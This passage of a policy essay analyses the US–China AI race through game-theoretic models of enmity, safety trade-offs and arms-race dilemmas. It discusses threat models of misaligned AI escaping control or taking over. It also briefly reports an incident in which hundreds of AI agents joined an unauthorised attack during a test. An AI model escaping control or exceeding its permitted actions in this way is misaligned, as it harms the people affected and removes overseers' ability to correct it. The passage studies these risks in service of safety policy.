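Race models combine these judgements in a single number, enmity. Suppose the future is worth 1 on average if a democracy wins, allowing for the chance that it behaves badly, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If the future is worth V when an autocracy wins and keeps control of its AI, enmity is 1 − V. At an enmity of 0, the winner's regime makes no difference. At 1, an autocratic victory is as bad as extinction, and above 1 it is worse.

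Let p be the chance that the autocracy's rule becomes permanent, L the loss if it does, and T the loss if it doesn't. Then:

enmity = p × L + (1 − p) × T

The numbers below are invented, but each row describes a view that a reasonable person could hold.

| View of an autocratic victory | p | L | T | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regime will probably change, and life under it is mostly good | 10% | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
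| Permanent rule is as likely as not, and would destroy more than half of the future's value | 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Permanent rule is likely, and would be somewhat worse than extinction | 80% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

The highest value is about 20 times the lowest. Someone who expects a permanent regime built on torture could choose a value well above 1, while someone who expects China to liberalise and leave other countries alone could choose one close to 0. Better studies of police cameras would do little to narrow this range, because most of the disagreement is about how likely a regime is to last forever and how good life would be under one that did.

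## How much extra risk would the difference justify?

Someone who puts enmity at 0.05 should accept hardly any extra risk to keep an autocracy from winning, while someone who puts it at 0.98 might accept a great deal. Models of technology races help quantify this. They also address the separate problem that competitors who fear each other may take more risk than is good for either of them.

### Racing to the precipice

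In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose s = 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

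Each team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- 1 if the team wins and its AI works;
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e is enmity;
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. When µ is much larger, dropping precautions helps a team very little.

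Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, which they think is close to the real situation, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Their reason is that researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build.

Suppose a team in this position cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n equally matched teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

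s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Higher enmity lowers safety because a team that fears its rival's success gains more by getting ahead. Adding teams also lowers safety. Each team becomes less likely to win, so its own shortcuts are less likely to cause the disaster, but getting ahead is worth as much as before.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when nobody knows the gap in capability between the teams. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. Its safety is then the gap between the two teams divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. When nobody knows the gap, no team knows that it is in a close race.

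In another version of the model, teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When ability matters a lot, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely, and this is the only case in which more competitors can make the race safer.

The values in the table come from their formulas with µ = 1. The three enmity levels correspond to seeing a rival's victory as mildly bad, seriously bad or catastrophic.

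| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| 0.33 | 0% | 29% | 39% | 54% |
| 0.98 | 49% | 66% | 80% | 83% |

These chances of disaster depend on µ, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. If µ were 2 instead of 1, the 66% for two teams would fall to 41%. But risk rises with enmity in every column.

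The teams in the model have no governments, but enmity, e, can represent concern about regime type. An American who dreads a Chinese victory has a high e. Both sides have the same e in the model, which can be realistic, because Chinese leaders also have a high e if they believe that a victorious America would try to remove them, as Amodei's hopes for an "eternal 1991" might suggest.

In the model, a race can also add risk without making either team more likely to win. With two teams, unknown capabilities and an enmity of 0.98, each team chooses a safety level of 0.51, which leaves a 49% chance of disaster. Each team wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution. A government's willingness to take a risk in a race is therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth taking.

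Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. This is good advice if rivals overestimate how bad the other's victory would be, but harder to follow if an autocratic victory really would be terrible, since trust doesn't change what a regime would do with a decisive advantage.

### A break-even rule

The model describes what competitors would do. A simple calculation can show how much risk a democracy should accept. Give a safe democratic win a value of 1, loss of control 0, and a safe autocratic win v, so that v is 1 minus enmity. Let p be the chance that the democracy is first and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. The expected value of a policy is then:

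(1 − q) × [p + (1 − p) × v]

Suppose that if the democracy shows restraint, it has a 50% chance of being first (p = 0.5) and the chance of loss of control is 10% (q = 0.10). Suppose also that racing raises p to 0.8 but increases q. These numbers are invented, but they let us calculate how high q can go before racing stops being worthwhile.

If v = 0.5, a safe autocratic win is valued halfway between a safe democratic win and loss of control. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Racing is worth (1 − q) × 0.9, which equals 0.675 when q, the chance of loss of control, is 25%. On these numbers, a democracy should race only if that chance stays below 25%.

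The middle column below gives the same limit for other values of v. The last column gives the limit if the rival speeds up in response, so that racing raises the democracy's chance of being first only to 0.6.

| Value of a safe autocratic win (v) | Highest acceptable q if racing gives p = 0.8 | Highest acceptable q if racing gives p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 11% |

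Someone who thinks an autocratic victory would be as bad as extinction can accept more than four times the original risk, while someone who thinks it would reduce the future's value by a tenth can accept only about three extra percentage points. There is a limit even for the first person, because a democracy gains nothing by being first if it loses control of its AI.

The last column shows how much the case for racing depends on the rival's response. If the rival speeds up as much as the democracy does, p returns to 0.5 and racing is worthwhile only if it is no more dangerous than restraint. This is true at every value of v in the table, so a supporter of racing has to show both that an autocratic victory would be bad and that the United States can pull ahead.

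The rule so far assumes that a winning democracy stays democratic. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance it turns autocratic after winning, and that this outcome is worth v. At v = 0.5, a democratic win is worth 0.85 on average instead of 1, and the limit falls from 25% to about 22%. The change is small because the chance of turning autocratic reduces the value of winning under both policies. At v = 0 the limit stays the same, since both policies lose 30% of their value.

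It matters much more if racing makes the change of regime more likely, for example through secrecy and haste. If the chance is 20% under restraint and 40% under racing, the limit falls to about 15% at v = 0.5, and from 44% to 25% at v = 0. So the people with the strongest reason to fear autocracy should worry most about what a race would do to their own government.

A negative v means that an autocratic victory would be worse than extinction. At v = −0.5, the limit rises to about 68%. At −1, restraint has an expected value of zero, so racing is worthwhile at any risk short of certain loss of control. Below −1, even certain loss of control is better than restraint under the rule. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such cases by capping enmity at 1, since a team with higher enmity would rather have a disaster than let its rival win.

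These results follow from the arithmetic, but they depend heavily on whether life under a permanent tyranny would be worth living, which few people can judge with confidence. A small change of opinion on this can move the acceptable risk from about 50% to nearly 100%. The rule also leaves out the option that nobody builds the AI, which someone with a negative v should find most attractive.

The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. On that view, extinction is so much worse than slavery that v in the rule would be close to 1, so hardly any extra risk would be acceptable.

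The two projects might also carry different risks. Some supporters of racing argue that a Chinese project would be more careless, which would be another reason to get there first. If racing changes only the American project's chance of losing control, then at v = 0.5 the limit on that chance is 27% when the Chinese risk is 10%, and 31% when the Chinese risk is 30%. A more careless rival therefore justifies some extra risk, but not much. At v = 0 it justifies none, because a Chinese victory is worth nothing whatever its risk. If the United States were the more careless of the two, the difference would be a reason against racing.

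### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The break-even rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in practice each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. People who call the race inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's payoffs with those Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to explain the view they oppose. Only the order of the payoffs within each column matters.

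| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ in the first two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race, so a treaty would need strong enforcement. In the trust dilemma, it would hold back, because the dangers of racing, including war and loss of control, outweigh the prize. Making a mutual race more dangerous isn't enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at one point lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, but each side still gets more from racing alone (4) than from mutual restraint (3).

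Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a race could start anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if China would build only out of fear that the United States will, an agreement could lower the 20% chance.

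With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because the table gives mutual restraint a value of 10. If that value were 3, the threshold would be 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections wouldn't have to be perfect, which is right if the dangers of racing are as great as they believe.

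The information that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous is about how capable a rival is, whereas an agreement requires information about whether a rival is building. An inspector might confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model without learning much about how good its owner's algorithms are. In practice, inspections could reveal some of both kinds of information.

### How enmity changes the game

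High enmity can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The clearest demonstration comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that goes at normal speed while its rival accelerates is first with probability x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

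(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. A − B is the difference between winning and losing, so it corresponds to enmity. Suppose x is 0.2, so that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. If A is 1 and c is 0.15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when A − B is above 0.5. Each side is therefore tempted to cheat at an enmity of 0.98, but at 0.33 both can keep to an agreement as long as each expects the other to.

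Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a model in which loss of control can be much worse than a rival's victory. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Their formulas can be converted to the enmity scale. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the results are:

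- Below an enmity of about 0.10, each state pauses even if the other races.
- Between about 0.10 and 0.39, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above about 0.39, both race.

These boundaries depend on the assumptions. When the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, the upper boundary rises to about 0.57, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. If one state is ahead, another stable outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. But opinions about an autocratic victory vary enough to cover all three results in the list. People who agree about the risk of losing control can therefore disagree about whether a treaty is possible, because they disagree about how bad it would be to lose the race.

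*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, disputes the connection with enmity. It replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. On his view, a country that holds back can't retaliate if its rival builds in secret, so deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The essay answers that if both sides pause, neither loses. A state that is sure its rival will hold back is therefore choosing between racing alone and the present situation, and how bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect that choice. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state should hold back whenever the risk of disaster is above 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

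The models reach different conclusions because restraint means something different in each. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly develop AGI, so restraint only makes development slower and safer. Roussel and colleagues also assume that somebody eventually wins after a pause. In both models, each side still fears losing under an agreement, which gives it a reason to cheat. In the LessWrong essay, an agreement removes that fear as long as both sides comply. This makes enmity a bigger obstacle to a temporary slowdown than to an indefinite ban, although the fear would return if both sides expected the ban to collapse. Enmity could also matter indirectly under a ban if a government wants to win largely because winning would remove its rival.

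An agreement may be much harder once a race is under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a possible catastrophe then stops deterring anyone. If the rival will deploy its AI regardless, waiting doesn't protect a country from the rival's mistakes. The loss from a catastrophe is the same whether the country waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the decision, leaving the benefit of being first. The loss also cancels out in the RAND model, where both countries suffer a loss of c as soon as one of them accelerates.

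The cancellation depends on the assumption that one country's caution doesn't make the world much safer. That is reasonable if the rival is about to finish, but less so if the rival is years away or is hurrying only because it feels chased. Tan also assumes that the country that finishes second gets almost nothing. Proposed remedies under those conditions include sharing the prize and making whoever deploys a dangerous system pay for the harm. Sharing the prize works by lowering enmity and is easier to imagine between two companies than between two governments that each expect the other to use its victory against them.

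### What the models leave out

All these models treat a country as one decision-maker with stable aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to think about the next election, and may prefer a policy that helps the party in the short term. A Chinese leader may care more about staying in power than about what is best for China. Companies also make many of the important decisions, and they compete with other companies in the same country. An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't remove that competitive pressure unless it also bound the companies.

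Most of the models also stop when the first AI arrives. But the loser might still build a second system, which would bring another chance of disaster. A careful winner would then be much less reassuring unless it could stop its rivals or persuade them to be careful too.

Timing is another difficulty. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. This suggests that governments should try to reach an agreement early, before either thinks AGI is near. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the contest between the United States and China as a series of interactions.

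Safety precautions don't always slow development. Some make an AI more useful, since customers want systems that follow instructions. Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing down would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. If safety research needs time as well as better models, racing still raises q, but nobody knows by how much.

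The models also leave out most of what a losing state could do besides race or hold back, such as sabotaging or bombing its rival's data centres. High enmity would make such attacks more tempting too, since a government that expects to lose everything has less reason to avoid war. The break-even rule counts only the risk of losing control, so if racing also makes war more likely, the highest acceptable chance of losing control is lower than the rule gives.

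Governments act on the risks they perceive, which may be far from the real ones. Suppose v is 0.5 and American officials think racing carries a 15% chance of losing control. Under the rule, they should race, since the limit is 25%. If the true chance is 40%, they have made a terrible mistake while following the rule correctly. Officials who overestimate how much racing would improve their chance of being first could make the same mistake even if they were right about the danger.

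## Does it matter who wins if nobody can control the AI?

If the first superintelligence escapes human control, it won't matter whether a democracy or an autocracy built it, because no president, court or party committee will decide what it does. This objection threatens the argument for a democratic lead more than doubts about China's intentions do, because even someone who accepts every claim about how badly an autocracy would behave can still raise it.

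The objection is older than the essays of 2024. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex days after OpenAI launched, the blogger Scott Alexander considered what people should do if a "Dr. Evil" used superintelligent AI. His answer was to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because he thought humanity had no right to expect that anyone at all would control the first superintelligence.

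### A race with no winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this idea against Amodei's entente in October 2024. In *The Hopium Wars*, he doesn't claim that autocracies are harmless. His case has four steps:

1. If the United States and its allies build more powerful AI as fast as they can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both sides will neglect safety.
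2. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. AGI need not be near for this to matter, as long as it arrives before a method of control does.
3. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including the one that built it.
4. Both sides therefore lose if either one finishes. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race".

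The argument depends mostly on its second step. Tegmark complains that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his opinions. He expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory and other software, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AGI could take over, and merely predict that it won't.

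These are good reasons to doubt that a method of control will be ready in time, but they don't prove that none will be. One reader replied that researchers are trying many approaches to alignment and only a few need to work. Another thought that decent plans already existed for aligning AI agents built on language models, so the contest was "not clearly a suicide race".

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, describes human extinction as the "default consequence" of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing the systems' goals into code.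 Training rewards behaviour, so a system can learn to behave well while acquiring goals that nobody intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares's warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies even to a careful company in a free country. Tegmark thinks a race would prevent developers from solving the control problem in time, while Yudkowsky and Soares think even an unhurried developer would fail with anything like present methods. They want governments to put advanced chips under international monitoring and to be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued for a binding freeze on most advanced AI research.

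Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the book's confident claims rest on general arguments and analogies. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But the case for the book's proposals doesn't require certainty. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he still thinks the proposals deserve serious consideration. His endorsement appears on the book's website, with the page *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

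### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people hope to get from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to prove their products met them.

Some of those existing standards are numerical. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark puts the current risk of a nuclear meltdown below 0.0001% per year, and he wants a similar guarantee for AGI before anyone builds it, even if that takes another couple of decades.

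Tegmark expects Washington and Beijing each to ban uncontrollable AGI at home without first signing a treaty, because neither government wants one of its own companies to overthrow it. Both would then have an interest in making other countries do the same. The plan also answers the fear that an autocracy will win the race, because nuclear deterrence would still protect both sides if neither built AGI.

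Several readers thought the plan assumed what it needed to prove. If "tool AI" just means controllable AI, then advising people to build only tool AI is advising them to build AI safely. It's easy to show that people can control a program that predicts protein shapes, but much harder to show it for a general assistant. One reader warned that even a harmless assistant might be "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants.

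Self-interest may not be enough to restrain governments either. A government could set strict standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Its leaders might prefer some chance of losing control of AGI to the other side taking over. Restraint then requires either inspections or a shared belief that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable, and people disagree about whether it is.

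Enforcement would also get harder with time. One reader expected better algorithms to make dangerous AGI possible in small data centres within ten years, and eventually on home computers. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and perhaps block encrypted messages. A long ban meant to protect humanity from AI could therefore require the kind of surveillance that supporters of a democratic lead want to prevent. This problem is more serious for an indefinite ban than for a pause of a few years.

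### Why racing makes control harder

Tegmark says little about how speed causes a loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fill this in, and they accept for the sake of argument that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage. They ask only what a selfish country should do, but think the same arguments defeat the moral case for racing. They list five possible catastrophes:

- A misaligned AGI takes over.
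- A person or group misuses an AGI that obeys them.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens societies until they collapse.
- People hand so many decisions to obedient AI systems that they can no longer take them back.

A technical solution to misalignment would prevent only the first catastrophe. Preventing the others also requires laws, agreements and public debate, which AI can't speed up very much. A race leaves less time for all of these and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. The winner's regime matters most for the second catastrophe. The last could happen as easily in a democracy as in an autocracy, since companies everywhere have reason to replace slow human decisions with faster ones.

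The same paper borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. If tests show that the next system will fall outside the safety range, the developer has to stop until its safety methods improve. A developer that refuses to stop for fear of losing the race gains little from the tests.

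Rapid self-improvement might create a decisive lead, but it also leaves developers less time to check each new system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that rapid self-improvement makes it more likely that no government will control the AI, and so that none will gain the advantage.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in terms of international relations. No authority stands above states today, but a state with a decisive advantage could come to rule the others. If the AI escapes control, however, the AI could end up at the top instead. They think any analysis that leaves out this possibility is "drastically incomplete", though they don't dismiss the importance of the winner's regime.

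### Is control likely enough?

Defenders of a democratic lead can accept all this and still think humans will probably keep control. Noosphere89, a commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism 50% to 75% likely if nobody acts to prevent it. The second range is a guess about Amodei's opinion, but anyone who held both views would have good reason to care who wins.

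Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That share is high for such a worrying development, but an AI that seeks power might not get it.

The winner's regime matters less as losing control of the AI becomes more likely. Suppose again that racing raises a democracy's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and that a safe autocratic win is half as good as a safe democratic one. If the chance of losing control is 10% without a race, then under the break-even rule racing is worthwhile if it adds at most 15 percentage points to that risk. The limit falls to about eight points if the chance without a race is 50%, and to less than one point if it is 95%. The winner's regime becomes irrelevant only if control is certain to fail, but it stops justifying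 much extra risk well before then.

### Does the risk depend on who builds the AI?

The objection assumes that every builder is about equally likely to lose control. Alexander didn't assume this in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post. After dismissing Dr. Evil, he suggested imagining a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI for as long as necessary, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants to proceed as quickly as possible. His post therefore supports one of the defenders' replies as well as the objection. If a careful developer could keep control and a careless one couldn't, it would matter a great deal who came first.

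Defenders would still have to show that developers in democracies are more careful. Employees in a democracy can warn journalists and legislators more safely, and some at American AI companies have done so. But an autocracy can order a company to stop without waiting for a new law, and a ruling party has good reason to fear anything that might replace it. Tegmark thought in 2024 that Chinese leaders seemed more worried about losing control than Western ones, though Noosphere89 considered his evidence fairly weak.

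Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned. This suggests that democracies and autocracies can both be careless about AI safety.

Recent accidents don't allow a fair comparison either. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. The public knows about this partly because OpenAI and outside investigators published reports. A Chinese company may have had similar accidents without disclosing them, or none at all.

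### What if a rival builds it anyway?

Defenders also argue that restraint by one country doesn't protect it from another country's AI. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* pointed out that if the United States were highly confident China would pursue AGI regardless, racing could be its best option even if an AI takeover were highly likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic because a country can influence its rival through agreements or threats.

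Even if China would build superintelligence anyway, racing to build it first makes sense only if a country is reasonably likely to keep control of its own AI. If any superintelligence would escape and kill everyone, a country that knew its rival was building one would gain nothing by finishing first and would have strong reason to stop the rival. Someone who defends racing by saying "China will build it anyway" is therefore disagreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares about control as well as about China.

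The danger to bystanders also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a state that loses control of its AI endangers the security of all states, so each has an interest in its rivals keeping control of theirs. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods even with competitors. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method of controlling AI could also make a rival's AI more useful, so governments may be less willing to share it.

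Being first might not end the danger. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning it. Other countries would know that AGI was possible and would hurry to copy or steal it, perhaps within a year or two. Each new project would bring another chance to lose control, unless the winner could stop the others or its own AI could protect it from theirs.

### Probabilities and values

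Much of this dispute is about probabilities. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* expressed the point in a formula:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

Two people can agree that AI would probably make authoritarian rule permanent if humans kept control of it, but disagree about whether humans would keep control. Suppose permanent authoritarianism would follow half the time if they did. The overall chance of such a regime is then 45% if humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, but 5% if they have a 10% chance. Tegmark and Amodei disagree mostly about this chance of keeping control. The other disagreements about probability are over whether a rival would build AGI regardless and whether some builders would be safer than others. Evidence could narrow all of these disagreements, although the best evidence about controlling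 a superintelligence might arrive too late to use.

Even if everyone accepted the same probabilities, people would still disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Some think permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The warning is notable coming from Schmidt, who also chaired the commission that called AI competition a contest of values.

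A few people don't think it would be a disaster if AI replaced humans. Tegmark mentions Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, who has asked why the smartest beings shouldn't become powerful. Someone with that view wouldn't see a high chance of losing control as a reason to slow down.

Tegmark also expects that a global referendum would reject replacing humanity with machines, and he finds it hypocritical to defend democracy by letting a tiny minority risk everyone's life. One reader answered that a referendum in the seventeenth century might have stopped the industrial revolution. But factories didn't threaten to kill everyone, so the comparison does little to justify the risk. A stronger reply from a defender of racing is that a Chinese developer wouldn't ask the world's permission either. That may justify acting without a referendum, but it doesn't make the decision democratic.

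### Does fear of autocracy crowd out misalignment?

Some critics separately argue that people who concentrate on beating an autocracy stop paying attention to misalignment. This could be true even if the winner's regime matters a great deal. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, competitors who dread a rival's victory take fewer precautions, which is one way this could happen. But a document that mentions China often and misalignment rarely is weak evidence for the claim, because whoever wrote it may never have worried about misalignment. Better evidence would be someone rejecting a safety measure because of competition with an autocracy.

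Aschenbrenner's essays show that someone who fears China can still take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In the chapter just before "The Free World Must Prevail", he describes reliable control of AI much smarter than humans as an unsolved problem and warns that failure could be catastrophic. But his fear of China led him to recommend a race that his critics think would increase this danger.

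The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies. But the plan also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of advanced models for national security risks. It plainly emphasizes speed, though that doesn't show that officials would have done more about misalignment if they had been less worried about China.

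President Trump's statements are better evidence that competition can reduce caution. In September 2026, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Rendall and colleagues report that his administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason to oppose it. But Trump wants a national victory, and his case for it doesn't depend on China being an autocracy. Critics who dislike regulation for other reasons may also cite China because it is convenient.

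OpenAI has used the argument in a similar way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company opposed restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. OpenAI had a commercial reason to oppose those restrictions, and copyright has little to do with misalignment.

The timing of cuts can also be misleading. In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all federal employees still in their probationary period for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, these employees included most of the government's AI staff, some of whom worked on safety. The administration was promising global AI dominance at the time, but the cuts applied across the government, so the contest with China doesn't explain them.

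When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he answered by comparing governments. This is the closest thing to an example of regime type itself crowding out the question of control, but one interview answer can't show how common this is.

Others treat the two concerns as compatible. O'Keefe's coalition would combine export controls with safety rules for its own members. Amodei's June 2026 essay also pairs a lead over China with mandatory safety tests. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that the more important AI is, the more important it is for the free world to get it first, but he argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If he is right, fear of a Chinese victory is not a reason to oppose safety measures.

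These writers were already worried about superintelligence, which limits what their example can prove. Anyone who expects superintelligence has reason to fear both a permanent dictatorship and an AI that escapes. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to consider it science fiction, and those policymakers will worry about neither, though they may still want to beat China in ordinary technology. Whether people discuss misalignment could therefore depend more on whether they believe in superintelligence than on whether they fear autocracy. A fairer test would be to ask two similar groups of officials about the same safety rule, after only one group had read that China's government would misuse a lead.

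## Would a democracy with a lead spend it on safety?

Critics of racing argue that it makes humans more likely to lose control of AI. Supporters of a democratic lead reply that the danger comes from a close race, and that a country far enough ahead can pause to make its systems safe and still finish first.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead. Suppose AI systems have begun to improve themselves rapidly, and American developers aren't sure they can control the next one. With a two-year lead, they could delay for six months, or move much of their compute to safety research, and still be about 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would put them four months behind, so he expects they wouldn't delay. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race might hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind.

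A long lead makes a country safer only under certain conditions:

- The lead is real, and the leaders know roughly how long it is.
- Rivals can't steal it.
- Someone has the power to spend it.
- Whoever has that power recognises when to stop.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most 2026 estimates of the American lead over China fall between six and nine months, though they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared when similar models became public and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, based on scores in dozens of tests. The US Commerce Department studied a single leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about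 eight months behind, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Anthropic gives a vaguer estimate of "at least several months".

Another way to estimate the lead is to compare computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The Institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by training on the answers of American models.

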